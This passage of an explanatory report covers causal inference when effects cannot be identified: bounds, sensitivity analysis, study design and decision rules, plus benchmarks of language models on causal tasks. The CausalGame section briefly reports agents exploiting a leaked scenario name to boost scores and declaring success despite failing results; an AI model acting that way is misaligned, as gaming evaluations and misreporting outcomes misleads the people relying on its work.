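|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 47.3% | 13.9% | 7.3% | 31.5% |
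| Placebo | 0% | 0% | 8.1% | 91.9% |

In this trial we can check the program's answer by hand. Nobody in the placebo group took the drug, so 8.1% is the improvement rate if no one takes it. If everyone took it, at least the 47.3% of the drug group who took it and improved would improve. At most, all of the 38.8% who didn't take it would improve too, making 86.1%. The ATE therefore lies between 0.473 − 0.081 = 0.392 and 0.861 − 0.081 = 0.780. Even the lower bound is a large average benefit, and it requires no assumption about who the 38.8% were.

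According to Swanson and colleagues, simpler "natural" bounds for an instrument are never wider than the sum of the two noncompliance rates, which here is 0.388. The Balke–Pearl bounds are narrower than the natural bounds only if the data violate certain inequalities, which can happen only if there are defiers. Assuming there are no defiers therefore doesn't narrow the range for the ATE, although it does identify the effect on compliers.

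Whether a bound is sharp depends on the assumptions. The natural bounds are sharp if the analyst assumes only that assignment is unrelated to each potential outcome separately. The Balke–Pearl bounds are sharp under the stronger assumption that assignment is unrelated to the two potential outcomes jointly, which random assignment guarantees.

### Automatic bounds from a graph

*A General Method for Deriving Tight Symbolic Bounds on Causal Effects* (2020), by Michael Sachs and colleagues, gives algorithms that turn a causal graph and a question into a linear program, so analysts no longer need to set up each program by hand. The result is a formula for each bound in terms of the observed probabilities. The bounds are provably sharp for one class of graphs and questions. For a broader class, they are valid but may be wider than necessary. *Accessible Computation of Tight Symbolic Bounds on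 Causal Effects* (2022) adds a graphical interface.

The main practical limit is the number of response types. A yes-or-no variable has four response types with one yes-or-no cause, 256 with three, and 65,536 with four. The variables must also be categorical, so the analyst has to divide a continuous measurement such as blood pressure into bands.

Linear programming doesn't work for some graphs because they lead to equations that multiply unknown shares together, for example when two hidden causes are independent. Balke and Pearl warned that a search that stops at a local maximum produces false bounds, because it misses more extreme models that also fit the data. Autobound, a program by Guilherme Duarte and colleagues, avoids this by approaching each bound from outside. If it stops early, its range may be too wide but is still valid.

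*Partial Identification under Causal Orders by Linear Programming* (2026) gives a method for computing bounds when analysts know the order in which variables can affect one another but not the full graph. One of its examples is the share of people who would recover only with the treatment. In the two-worlds table, that share could be anything from 0 to 0.7. If a lottery decided who got the treatment, the share must be between 0.4 and 0.6. The range of possible answers can therefore be fairly narrow even when a perfect experiment cannot determine the exact one.

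Recent methods replace exact optimisation with neural networks. *Estimating Causal Bounds from Observational Data With Neural Generative Models* (2026) represents each equation of a structural causal model with a small network. It searches for the models with the largest and smallest effects among those that nearly reproduce the data, then extrapolates to models that reproduce the data exactly. So far the method works only for variables with a finite number of values.

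A faster approach is to train one network on many simulated datasets whose true effects are known, then apply it to new data. *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (2026) does this for many kinds of causal question, and *IV-ICL* (2026) does it for instrumental variables. In a simulation of airline ticket sales with 2,048 observations per dataset, every method except a fully Bayesian one produced intervals that always contained the true effect, and IV-ICL's were the narrowest.

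Intervals like these don't carry the same guarantee as sharp bounds. The survey *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) explains that IV-ICL estimates a probability distribution for the effect and uses its quantiles as the bounds. When an effect is unidentifiable, that distribution depends on which worlds were common in the training simulations, even with unlimited data. If worlds like B were rare in those simulations, the network could return a range that excludes 0 for the two-worlds table, although 0 fits the data perfectly.

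### Adding sampling error

An identified set keeps its width as the sample grows, unlike a confidence interval, which shrinks towards a single point. An analyst has to estimate the bounds from a sample, so the reported range should also allow for sampling error.

With 1,000 people, each bound in the two-worlds example has a standard error of about 0.0145. A 95% margin of 1.96 standard errors extends the range from (−0.3, 0.7) to about (−0.328, 0.728). With 100,000 people, the extended range would be about (−0.303, 0.703). More data would narrow the range toward a width of 1 but never below it.

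Guido Imbens and Manski pointed out in 2004 that a smaller margin is enough if the aim is to cover only the true effect, not the whole identified set. If the true effect is exactly at the lower bound, the interval can miss it only by starting too high, because the upper end is far away. The whole 5% risk of error can therefore go on one side, which reduces the margin to 1.645 standard errors and the range to about (−0.324, 0.724).

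This shortcut fails when the identified set is very narrow, because the interval could then miss the effect on either side. Imbens and Manski therefore choose the number of standard errors $C$ that solves

$$\Phi\!\left(C + \frac{\Delta}{s}\right) - \Phi(-C) = 0.95,$$

where $\Delta$ is the estimated width of the identified set, $s$ is the larger standard error of the two bounds, and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The solution is 1.96 when the width is zero and approaches 1.645 as the width grows.

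*CausalSmith* (Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) describes a library of causal-inference results written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The library includes proofs of Manski's ATE bounds, the sharpness of the Balke–Pearl bounds and the coverage of Imbens and Manski's interval.

### Sensitivity analysis

Bounds show which effects are possible under given assumptions, while sensitivity analysis shows how strong hidden confounding would have to be to overturn an estimate.

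The argument goes back to a dispute over smoking. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues argued that if some hidden factor explained why smokers had nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, it would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Nobody had found such a factor.

The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, turns this argument into a number. Suppose a hidden factor is $r$ times as common among treated people as among untreated people, and multiplies the chance of the outcome by $s$. It can inflate the risk ratio (the outcome rate among the treated divided by the rate among the untreated) by at most $rs/(r+s-1)$. Setting $r$ and $s$ to the same value $E$, and asking when the factor could explain the whole observed ratio $RR$, gives

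$$\frac{E^2}{2E-1} = RR, \qquad \text{so} \qquad E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}.$$

For a ratio below 1, one first takes its inverse. In the two-worlds table the ratio is 0.8/0.4 = 2, so the E-value is $2 + \sqrt{2}$, or about 3.4.

The E-value gives the required strength of a confounder's associations with the treatment and the outcome only when the two are equally strong. If one is stronger, the other can be weaker. In world B, the hidden trait only doubles the chance of recovery, but it explains the entire association because everyone who took the treatment has the trait and no one else does. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (Xiang, Zhang and Feng, 2026), however, interprets the E-value as the strength that each of the two associations must reach, which makes it sound as if only a very strong confounder could explain the result.

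The E-value also depends only on the risk ratio. A study that measured every known confounder and a study that measured none get the same E-value if their risk ratios are equal, although hidden confounding is far more plausible in the second. The E-value doesn't account for selection bias or measurement error. To interpret it, an analyst needs to know how strong the remaining confounders could realistically be.

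A sensitivity analysis can give a bound when the analyst knows how strong hidden confounding could be. If the analyst is confident that the confounder's associations with treatment and outcome are each risk ratios of at most 1.5, confounding can inflate the observed risk ratio by a factor of at most 1.5²/2 = 1.125. The observed ratio of 2 in the two-worlds example would then imply a true ratio of at least 2/1.125, or about 1.78.

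Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett proposed a similar measure for linear regression in 2020. Their robustness value is the share of the remaining variation in both treatment and outcome that a hidden confounder would have to explain to reduce the estimate to zero. It needs only the estimate's $t$-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) and the degrees of freedom (the number of observations minus the number of fitted coefficients):

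$$RV = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{f^4 + 4f^2} - f^2\right), \qquad f = \frac{|t|}{\sqrt{\text{degrees of freedom}}}.$$

If $t$ is 4 and there are 400 degrees of freedom, then $f$ is 0.2 and the robustness value is about 18%. Unequal strengths can matter here too, since a confounder that explained 40% of the variation in treatment and only 8% of the variation in outcome would be enough to reduce this estimate to zero.

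Cinelli and Hazlett suggest judging whether 18% is a lot by comparing the hidden confounder with a measured one, for example by asking what would happen if the hidden confounder were as strong as age. This gives the number some context that an E-value lacks. The comparison is informative only if the researchers measured something comparable to what they missed, and they may have missed the most important variable because it is hard to measure. The measure also applies to the coefficient of a linear regression, which may not equal the ATE if the effect varies between people.

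### Can language models produce bounds?

No published test appears to ask language models for bounds on an unidentifiable causal effect and check whether the bounds are right. In the CausalDS benchmark, Leban and colleagues accept only abstention when an effect is unidentifiable, so a model that worked out the correct range would get no credit. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) poses 174 questions about 139 real datasets and requires a point estimate with a standard error. *Does Reasoning Emerge?* (2024) tests models on the probability that one event was necessary or sufficient for another, but it doesn't ask for bounds, even though this probability can often only be bounded.

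CausalDS requires confidence intervals for identifiable effects, and every model had difficulty with this. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time. In about three quarters of the misses, the estimate was reasonable but the interval was too narrow. Models that understate sampling error may also understate the wider uncertainty about an unidentifiable effect, but nobody has tested this.

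Xiang and colleagues tested whether four models could do sensitivity analysis by giving them the details of four published studies and asking for 11 E-values without supplying the formula. ChatGPT-5 mini, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched every published value, while DeepSeek V3's errors ranged from −0.01 to 0.23. The models might have seen some of the published values in training, although the formula is simple enough to apply directly.

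The models also judged whether hidden confounding could explain each result. DeepSeek answered "possibly" every time. The other models' answers mostly varied with the E-value. They answered "unlikely" for 4.25 and often "highly likely" for values near 1.3. These answers are weak evidence of good judgment, since a simple cutoff on the E-value would produce much the same pattern. All four models named plausible hidden confounders, such as dust at work in a study of smoking and lung disease, but Xiang and colleagues did not ask how strong these might be.

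The most direct evidence that models can derive bounds comes from research mathematics. Tan and Syrgkanis built a system in which OpenAI and Anthropic models propose new theorems about causal inference and try to prove them. Of its 144 recorded runs, 54 concerned partial identification, the theory of bounds. The system's reviewers, also language models, judged 24 of these sound but not novel enough and rejected the other 30. One review described a result as "generic Manski-style outer containment". The models could apparently derive standard bounds when a topic called for them. An ordinary user asking about a spreadsheet doesn't mention bounds, so a model would first have to notice that the effect can't be identified and then decide which assumptions are credible enough to use.

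## What new study would make the question answerable?

A larger sample would not narrow the identified set, so a narrower answer requires a different kind of data. In the two-worlds example, a small randomised trial would be enough to tell the worlds apart. If researchers assigned the treatment by coin toss, recovery rates in the treated and untreated groups would differ by 40 percentage points in world A and not at all in world B.

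The definition of identifiability extends to proposed studies. A new study makes an effect identifiable if any two models that satisfy the assumptions, fit the existing data and produce the same results in the new study also imply the same effect. A study that would produce the same results in worlds A and B cannot distinguish between them.

### What each kind of study still has to assume

| New data | What must still hold for the data to give the average treatment effect (ATE) |
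|---|---|
| Randomise the treatment | People take what they are assigned, and the researchers record everyone's outcome |
| Randomise something that affects the treatment | It affects the outcome only through the treatment, and (in the simplest case) treatment and outcome share no hidden cause |
| Measure the confounder | There is no other unmeasured confounder, and every group contains treated and untreated people |
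| Measure a mediator | It carries the whole effect, and it shares no unmeasured cause with the treatment or the outcome |
| Find an instrument | The effect is linear and the same for everyone; otherwise the data give bounds, or the effect on compliers if there are no defiers |
| Sample the people left out | They reply whatever their outcome, and nothing else confounds the comparison |

Measuring the confounder would not make the question answerable in world B, because everyone with the hidden trait is treated and no one else is. Even if a survey recorded the trait, the ATE could still be anything from −0.3 to 0.7.

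A mediator study may need extra measurements too. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* gives a conditional version of the front-door criterion, in which the analyst also adjusts for measured confounders of the mediator. In the vaccine example, a good proposal would therefore include data on past infections as well as antibodies, since cautious people may have had fewer infections.

A small follow-up of people who did not reply can be very informative. In the earlier survey about a training course, 500 people who took the course never replied. Of those 500, 90% are well paid if only the course affected who replied, and 10% are if only pay did. Reaching a random 100 of them would easily distinguish the two explanations, as long as the well-paid people were no easier to reach than the others.

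### Randomising something other than the treatment

Often nobody can randomise the treatment. Bareinboim and Pearl (2012), in *Causal Inference by Surrogate Experiments*, asked when an experiment on another variable is enough to identify the treatment's effect, a property they call z-identifiability. In their example, researchers want to know the effect of cholesterol on heart disease and cannot set a person's cholesterol directly, but they can assign diets.

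Suppose diet affects cholesterol, and cholesterol affects heart disease. An unmeasured gene influences both diet and cholesterol, and unmeasured stress influences both diet and heart disease. Two back-door paths then run from cholesterol to heart disease:

- cholesterol ← diet ← stress → heart disease
- cholesterol ← gene → diet ← stress → heart disease

Adjusting for diet blocks the first path but opens the second, where diet is a collider. Not adjusting leaves the first path open. The ID algorithm returns failure on this graph, so no other formula can recover the effect from these data.

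If researchers assign the diets, neither the gene nor stress can influence diet any longer, and both paths disappear. Write $z$ for the assigned diet, $x$ for cholesterol and $y$ for heart disease. Diet affects the heart only through cholesterol, so once cholesterol is set, setting the diet as well changes nothing:

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = P(y \mid do(x), do(z)).$$

Once the diet is set, no back-door path remains, so observing a cholesterol level is as good as setting it:

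$$P(y \mid do(x), do(z)) = P(y \mid x, do(z)).$$

Suppose researchers put 1,000 people on one diet, and 120 of the 400 with high cholesterol develop heart disease, as do 60 of the other 600. High cholesterol therefore raises the risk from 10% to 30%. Bareinboim and Pearl point out that a single diet is enough in principle. In practice, several diets help to produce enough people at each cholesterol level. They also let researchers check the graph, because the 10% and 30% should be the same on every diet.

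The method depends on what the graph leaves out. If diet also affected the heart directly, for example through blood pressure, the experiment would give the effect of cholesterol among people placed on a diet. That can differ from the effect among people who choose their own diet, since stress influences the choice. If exercise affected both cholesterol and the heart, and nobody measured it, people with high and low cholesterol would differ in exercise even on the same diet, so the assigned diet would be only an instrument. Such an experiment may still be useful, because results can narrow the bounds on an effect without identifying it, though *CIDER-FM* (2026) notes that they can also leave the bounds unchanged.

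Economists use a similar approach called an encouragement design. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* describes a study by Esther Duflo and Emmanuel Saez of how financial knowledge affects retirement planning. They offered randomly chosen university employees money to attend an information session. If unmeasured interest in money matters affects both knowledge and planning, the offer is an instrument too, and the ATE of knowledge remains unidentifiable.

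In general, an experiment on $Z$ is enough if $Z$ affects the outcome only through the treatment, and the treatment's effect is identifiable in the graph without the arrows into $Z$. Bareinboim and Pearl presented a version of this condition as necessary and sufficient. The later econometrics survey, which Bareinboim co-wrote, calls it only sufficient. A program that labels proposed studies should therefore not reject a study just because it fails this test.

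### Combining separate studies

Lee, Correa and Bareinboim (2019), in *General Identifiability with Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments*, let the analyst start from any collection of observational and experimental results. Suppose one vaccine trial randomises vaccination and records only antibodies, while another gives randomly chosen people antibodies by infusion and records only infections. Neither trial shows how vaccination affects infections, but an analyst can chain them together:

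$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_m P(m \mid do(x))\,P(y \mid do(m)).$$

With the figures from the earlier example, this gives the same answer as the front-door formula. The calculation requires that the vaccine work only through antibodies, and that antibodies and infection share no unmeasured cause.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the do-calculus is complete for this problem, meaning that if its rules cannot derive the effect from a collection of studies, those studies are not enough to determine it. *Revisiting the General Identifiability Problem* (2022) found that previous work had ignored positivity, which the rules need to be valid, and gave a new algorithm that is sound and complete when positivity holds.

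### Finding the cheapest experiment

Any one of several experiments may be enough to make the effect identifiable. *Experimental Design for Causal Effect Identification* (Akbari, Etesami and Kiyavash, 2022) shows how to find the cheapest. An effect is unidentifiable because of hedges, which are pairs of variable groups, one inside the other. An experiment breaks a hedge by setting a variable that is in the outer group but not the inner one. The researcher therefore needs the cheapest set of variables that breaks every hedge.

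The diet graph is small enough to solve by hand. Here the inner group is heart disease alone. To form a hedge, the other variables must be connected to heart disease through hidden causes and must lead to it by arrows that stay within the group.

- **Cholesterol and heart disease** share no hidden cause, so they are not a hedge.
- **Diet and heart disease** share stress, but diet leads to heart disease only through cholesterol, which this pair leaves out.
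- **Diet, cholesterol and heart disease** meet both conditions, so they are a hedge, and the only one.

A trial that sets either diet or cholesterol would make the question answerable. If the diet trial costs $2 million and the cholesterol trial costs $5 million, the diet trial is the better choice. Akbari and colleagues give an impossible intervention an infinite cost, so the diet trial is also the better choice if nobody can control cholesterol.

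If unmeasured exercise also affects both cholesterol and heart disease, those two variables form a second hedge, which only an experiment on cholesterol can break. That experiment also breaks the first hedge, so the cheapest sufficient plan is to run it without the diet trial, at a cost of $5 million.

A plan with more interventions can cost less than one with fewer. Suppose an experimenter can break one hedge by setting A or B, and another by setting B or C. Setting B alone breaks both, but if B costs $5 million to set and A and C cost $1 million each, setting A and C is cheaper.

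The general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Akbari and colleagues' algorithm finds one hedge, computes the cheapest way to break the hedges found so far, and looks for another only if the effect is still unidentifiable. This avoids listing all the hedges, and in their simulations the algorithm often finished after a few rounds.

Their method assumes that the graph is known and, in its basic form, that the total cost of the interventions is the sum of their individual costs. It also treats observation as free, so it cannot show whether measuring a confounder would be cheaper than running a trial.

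### From a graph to a protocol

"Randomise diet" is a correct answer to the formal question, but nobody could run a study from it. In 2016 the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins proposed that researchers first write the protocol of a target trial, the randomised trial that would answer their question, even if they can only analyse existing records. It has seven parts, shown here for the training course:

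| Part of the protocol | Example |
|---|---|
| Eligibility | Unemployed adults who have never taken the course |
| Treatment strategies | Start the course within a month, or stay off it for a year |
| Assignment | A lottery |
| Follow-up | From the day of the lottery until one year later |
| Outcome | Weekly earnings at one year, from tax records |
| Causal contrast | The effect of the offer, or the effect of following the assigned strategy |
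| Analysis plan | Compare average earnings by lottery result; to estimate the effect of following the strategy, also adjust for the reasons people depart from it |

Several of these choices prevent problems that are easy to leave out of a causal graph. Tax records cover people who would not answer a survey. Without a common starting date, an analyst working from old records might compare people who finished the course with everyone else. Anyone who found a good job in the second week and dropped out would then count as untreated, which would make the course look worse than it is.

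Writing a protocol does not remove confounding. In existing records, no lottery decided who took the course, so the analyst has to assume that, among people with the same measured characteristics, taking it was as good as random.

The formal theory also assumes an unlimited sample, whereas a real trial needs enough people to detect the effect. For a yes-or-no outcome with rates $p_1$ and $p_0$, the usual approximation for the number of people per group is

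$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_0(1-p_0)}{(p_1 - p_0)^2},$$

which gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. To detect world A's difference between 80% and 40%, a trial needs only about 20 people per group. These 40 people would reveal more about the effect than the 100,000 rows of observational data in the earlier example. Detecting a rise from 40% to 45% would take about 1,530 per group.

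Non-compliance makes this harder. In the training-course example, the lottery changed enrolment for only half the people. That halves the difference in average earnings, so the trial needs about four times as many people to detect it. Non-compliance also changes what the trial identifies, because the researchers meant to randomise the course but randomised only the offer of a place, which is an instrument.

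Some experiments would be unethical. Researchers can't assign people to smoke, for example, although they can randomise help with quitting. Volunteers who consent to a trial may differ from the population in question, which reintroduces selection bias. Heart disease takes years to develop, so a team with funding for one year might measure cholesterol instead, but that would answer a different question.

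### How well do models propose studies?

No published test appears to give models an unidentifiable effect and ask which new data would identify it. InterveneBench comes closest to testing whether models can propose such a study, since it scores written study designs. In CausaLab and CausalGame, agents choose and carry out experiments in a simulator. None of the three tested GPT-6 Astra, which Leban and colleagues found far better than other models at recognising unidentifiable effects. Their results may therefore understate what the best current models can do.

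*InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) contains 744 published studies of real policies. A model reads a description of the policy and the dataset, then chooses a method, defines the treated and comparison groups, lists the variables and predicts the direction of the effect. A grader compares the answer with the published design. The main test uses 74 papers from 2025, which the models were less likely to have seen in training.

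GPT-5.1 had the highest overall score of the models working alone, 0.578 out of 1. It chose the published method 49% of the time. Of the 74 studies, 42 used difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in places that a policy reached with the change in places that it did not. A model that always named this method would have been right 57% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, the best at choosing a method among the models working alone, was right 54% of the time.

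Shi and colleagues also built STRIDES, a team of agents that drafts a design, simulates data for it, runs the analysis and criticises the result. It raised GPT-5.1's overall score to 0.665, mostly through better choices of outcome and control variables. The score for choosing the method rose only slightly, from 0.493 to 0.515.

The models' most common mistake was confusing difference-in-differences with instrumental variables. Many policies both arrive in different places at different times, which suggests difference-in-differences, and raise worries about hidden confounding, which suggests instrumental variables. In a breakdown of GPT-5.1's choices with STRIDES, this confusion accounts for 11 of the 22 errors. But the breakdown implies that 70% of the choices were right, which contradicts the 0.515 in the main results, so the pattern is more trustworthy than the counts. Models also rarely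 chose matching, which pairs treated people with similar untreated ones, and sometimes invented plausible but false explanations for an effect.

A design that differs from the published study's is not necessarily bad, since another method might have identified the effect equally well. The benchmark accepts only five methods, all for non-randomised data, so a model that proposed a new randomised trial would get no marks for its method. GPT-5.1 scored much higher on the older papers (0.746), which Shi and colleagues attribute to the model remembering the published studies.

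### How well do agents run experiments?

*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in a simulated laboratory where hidden equations link the properties of crystals. An agent sees a few past measurements, changes properties of one crystal, and predicts the resonance frequency of another that it can only observe. It also has to state which properties affect which, as arrows from cause to effect. The environment scores these arrows with $F_1$, which is 1 if the agent names every true arrow and no false ones.

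With six variables and no experiments, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time, but its $F_1$ was only 0.47. When it could combine observations with experiments, accuracy fell to 80% and $F_1$ rose to 0.80. Accuracy can be high when $F_1$ is low because an agent can use associations between a crystal's frequency and its other properties to predict the frequency, without knowing how those properties affect one another.

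The agents' main weakness was stopping too early. In the tests with four and five variables, they left about half of their experiments unused, whether they succeeded or failed. Failed runs typically ended with a hypothesis that contradicted the agent's data. When GPT-5-mini had to check its hypothesis against its data before answering, its accuracy with four variables rose from 48% to 60%. That is six more successes in 50 tasks, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

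The experiments in CausaLab are also weaker than randomisation. An agent can shift a property up or down, but the property's other causes still affect it. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy dropped to between 26% and 40% when a hidden disturbance could affect the frequency.

*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on a harder problem. An agent designs drones by dividing protection among seven components. It can send out 200 drones in up to ten batches, but sees damage only on those that return. It then submits a final design, which the simulator tests on 1,000 drones. In one family of scenarios, a working antenna helps the enemy detect the drone, so the survivors tend to have damaged antennas. This damage makes strengthening the antenna look sensible, but doing so makes the design worse.

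The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 68.0% survival. The best possible designs reach 78% to 85%, and leaving the initial design unchanged gives 49%. Language-model judges credited only 5% to 7% of sessions with identifying the cause. Their agreement on this was moderate, but the designs that agents tried show similar problems. In 74% of sessions on the antenna scenarios, the agent tried at most two settings for at least one component. In about 10%, it found a suitably weak antenna and then submitted a stronger one. In one session, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 70% survival with the antenna at 5, then submitted a design with it at 10.

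Failures of causal reasoning explain only part of the gap between 68% and the optimum, because the optimum assumes full knowledge of the simulator. Even if an agent used all 200 drones to compare a 68% design with a 78% design, the measured difference would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so the agent could easily pick the wrong one by trial and error. A fairer standard would be an ideal experimenter with the same 200 drones, but Chen and colleagues compared the agents only with simple strategies such as random designs.

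In early runs, the software leaked the scenario's hidden name, which some agents used to learn about the simulator. Those agents raised survival by 18.5 percentage points on average. Chen and colleagues then closed the leak. In 39 sessions, agents declared success although their design's measured survival was well below the winning threshold.

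## Is it better to abstain, give bounds or propose a study?

The best response to a causal question that the data cannot answer depends on what the asker can do next. Someone who has to decide tomorrow can't wait for a study, but wide bounds on the effect may be of little use to someone with a year and a research budget.

Besides abstaining, giving bounds or proposing a study, a model can give a conditional answer, such as "the effect is 0.4 if nothing unmeasured affects both treatment and recovery".

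| Response | What the model needs | What the asker can do with it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | A reason why the effect is unidentifiable | Stop relying on the claim | The model may not have looked for an answer |
| Conditional answer | An assumption that would identify the effect | Use the number, if they can vouch for the assumption | Nobody can judge the assumption, or people repeat the number without it |
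| Bounds | The data, and any assumptions that narrow the range | Check whether every value in the range leads to the same decision | The range is too wide, or rests on doubtful assumptions |
| Proposed study | A design that removes the obstacle | Collect the missing data | The study is too slow, costly or unethical, or could not change the decision |

### What makes a refusal informative

A bare refusal takes no work, since a model can give one without reading the data. Geng and colleagues therefore set three conditions for what they call a Wise Refusal:

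1. Name the threat to the claim, such as confounding or selection bias.
2. State the missing information that would settle the matter.
3. Decline to endorse the claim until someone supplies that information.

In one example, golfers who use a particular brand of ball score better, but they also tend to have more experience and stronger training routines. An informed refusal includes the point that experience and training could explain the scores. It also includes a question about whether anyone assigned brands at random to players of similar skill, or controlled for experience and training.

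"More research is needed" does not meet these conditions. A survey of ten times as many golfers would be more research, but it would have the same flaw. Phillips (2001), in *The economics of 'more research is needed'*, complained that health researchers constantly say this but do little to assess what the research would be worth. The most detailed of Chang's three answer formats is more specific, requiring the model to state what further evidence would change its verdict.

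A refusal can meet all three conditions and still be wrong. In the vaccine example, a model could output a request for data on caution even though the front-door formula makes that data unnecessary. The conditions make a refusal easier to check, but someone still has to check it against the graph.

Readers can also mistake a model's refusal to say that the treatment works for a claim that it doesn't. They would be wrong in world A, where the treatment works.

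### Conditional answers

The statement "the effect is 0.4 if nothing unmeasured affects both treatment and recovery" is correct in both worlds, since the condition is false in world B. It is most useful to someone who knows something the table leaves out. An official who assigned the treatment by lottery knows the condition holds and can accept the 0.4 without further investigation.

However, any number is correct under a strong enough condition. "The effect is 0 if a hidden trait explains the whole gap" is just as true, so a model that gives only the condition for 0.4 steers the reader towards that number. It can avoid this by giving several answers, each with its own assumptions. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) quotes the econometrician Elie Tamer, who calls this a "menu of estimates". The earlier list of ranges for the two-worlds example is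 such a menu, with narrower ranges under stronger assumptions. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) uses the name "Law of Decreasing Credibility" for the trade-off that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible.

A model can also switch to a question that the data can answer. For the training-course lottery, it could report the $60-a-week effect on compliers. Manski criticises economists for doing this because he thinks effects on compliers are not relevant to policy. That seems too strong for someone deciding whether to keep running the lottery, because compliers are the people whose enrolment it changes. But the criticism is fair for someone deciding whether to make the course compulsory. In both cases the model should say that it has changed the question.

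### A decision with an effect between 0 and 0.4

Suppose a health service has to give the treatment to everyone or to no one. It accepts the two assumptions that narrow the effect to between 0 and 0.4: that the treatment harms nobody, and that the people who took it would have done at least as well as the others if both groups had been treated or if neither had. The programme pays for itself only if the effect exceeds a threshold that depends on the programme's cost.

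If the threshold is 0.5, the service should reject the programme even though the data cannot identify the effect, because no effect in the range is large enough. A model that only abstained would not have given the service the conclusion it needed.

If the threshold is 0.1, the programme might or might not be worth adopting. If the true effect is 0, adopting it loses 0.1 per person, equivalent to 100 recoveries for every 1,000 people. If the true effect is 0.4, rejecting it loses 0.3 per person. Decision theorists call such a loss regret, meaning the gap between what a choice achieves and what the best choice would have achieved. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, suggests thinking of the largest possible regret as the most a policymaker might have to pay to compensate people for a wrong decision.

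The minimax-regret rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Here that option is adoption, which can lose at most 0.1, while rejection can lose at most 0.3. In general, if the effect lies between $L$ and $U$ and the threshold $c$ is somewhere in that range, adoption can lose at most $c - L$ and rejection at most $U - c$. The rule therefore favours adoption when

$$c < \frac{L+U}{2}.$$

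The midpoint here is 0.2, and at that threshold the two risks are equal.

| Threshold | Most that adoption can lose | Most that rejection can lose | Minimax-regret choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Adopt |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Tie |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Reject |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Reject |

These choices depend on the assumptions behind the range. If the service assumes only that the treatment harms nobody, the range is 0 to 0.7. The midpoint then rises to 0.35, so a service following the rule would adopt the programme at a threshold of 0.3. The programme might also be worth adopting at a threshold of 0.5, since the effect could be as high as 0.7.

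A more cautious rule, maximin, picks the option with the best worst case. Rejection always yields 0, while adoption could yield −0.1 at a threshold of 0.1, so maximin rejects the programme. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2023) proves that, for a large class of such problems, maximin keeps the status quo whatever the data show.

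Minimax regret has weaknesses too. Opocher notes that the worst case is often implausible, and world B is fairly extreme because a hidden trait fully determines who takes the treatment. Montiel Olea and colleagues show another weakness. When the identified set is wide enough, infinitely many ways of turning the data into a decision minimise the largest regret, and these can lead to different policies for the same data.

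If the service can treat only part of the population, it can reduce its largest regret by splitting. Manski gives a formula for the share to treat, which at a threshold of 0.1 is

$$\frac{0.3}{0.1 + 0.3} = 75\%.$$

The service then loses at most 0.075, either by treating three quarters of people without benefit (0.75 × 0.1) or by leaving out a quarter who would have benefited (0.25 × 0.3). If a lottery picks who gets the treatment, the split is also a randomised trial, so the service will learn the treatment's effect from the results.

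### What a Bayesian would do

A Bayesian gives each possible effect a probability and picks the option with the best expected result. Suppose that only worlds A and B are possible, and that world A has probability $p$. The expected effect is then $0.4p$, so at a threshold of 0.1 the Bayesian adopts the programme if $p$ is above 25%.

The table cannot help us choose $p$, because both worlds predict the same data. A Bayesian who starts with a 10% probability for world A still has 10% after a million rows, and one who starts with 60% still has 60%, so the two will never agree on whether to adopt.

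A prior can still be reasonable if it rests on other evidence, such as trials of similar treatments. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, object that researchers commonly have little credible basis for choosing one. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2024) describes a compromise in which the analyst puts a prior on the quantities the data identify and adds no restriction on the rest. The data may then not show whether the programme is worthwhile, so the analyst needs a further rule, such as one based on regret.

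### When a study is worth its cost

Minelli and Baio (2015) explain in *Value of Information* that a study is worth as much as the decision errors it prevents, and that one can then compare this value with the study's cost. No study can be worth more than a perfect one, which would reveal the exact effect.

A Bayesian who considers every effect from 0 to 0.4 equally likely would adopt the programme without a study if the threshold were 0.1. That would be a mistake a quarter of the time, when the effect is below 0.1, and the average loss in those cases would be 0.05. A perfect study is therefore worth 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125 per person, or 12.5 recoveries per 1,000 people.

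At a threshold of 0.2, adopting and rejecting look equally good, and either choice is wrong half the time, by 0.1 on average. A perfect study is then worth 0.05 per person, four times its value at the first threshold. At 0.5 it is worth nothing, because no result within the range would change the decision. Minimax regret ranks the three thresholds in the same order. The maximum loss that a perfect study removes is 0.1 at the first threshold, 0.2 at the second and zero at the third.

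*Interpretation of the Expected Value of Perfect Information and Research Recommendations* (2016) points out that a study may not be worth doing even if perfect information would be worth more than the study costs. Real studies leave some uncertainty, and people may go without a useful treatment while they wait. The blog Healthcare Economist summarises a 2007 paper by Eckermann and Willan that sets out three options: adopt without further research, adopt and run a trial, or delay the decision and run a trial. The second option avoids the delay, but it only works if some people can still go untreated for comparison.

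### Should the model offer a best guess?

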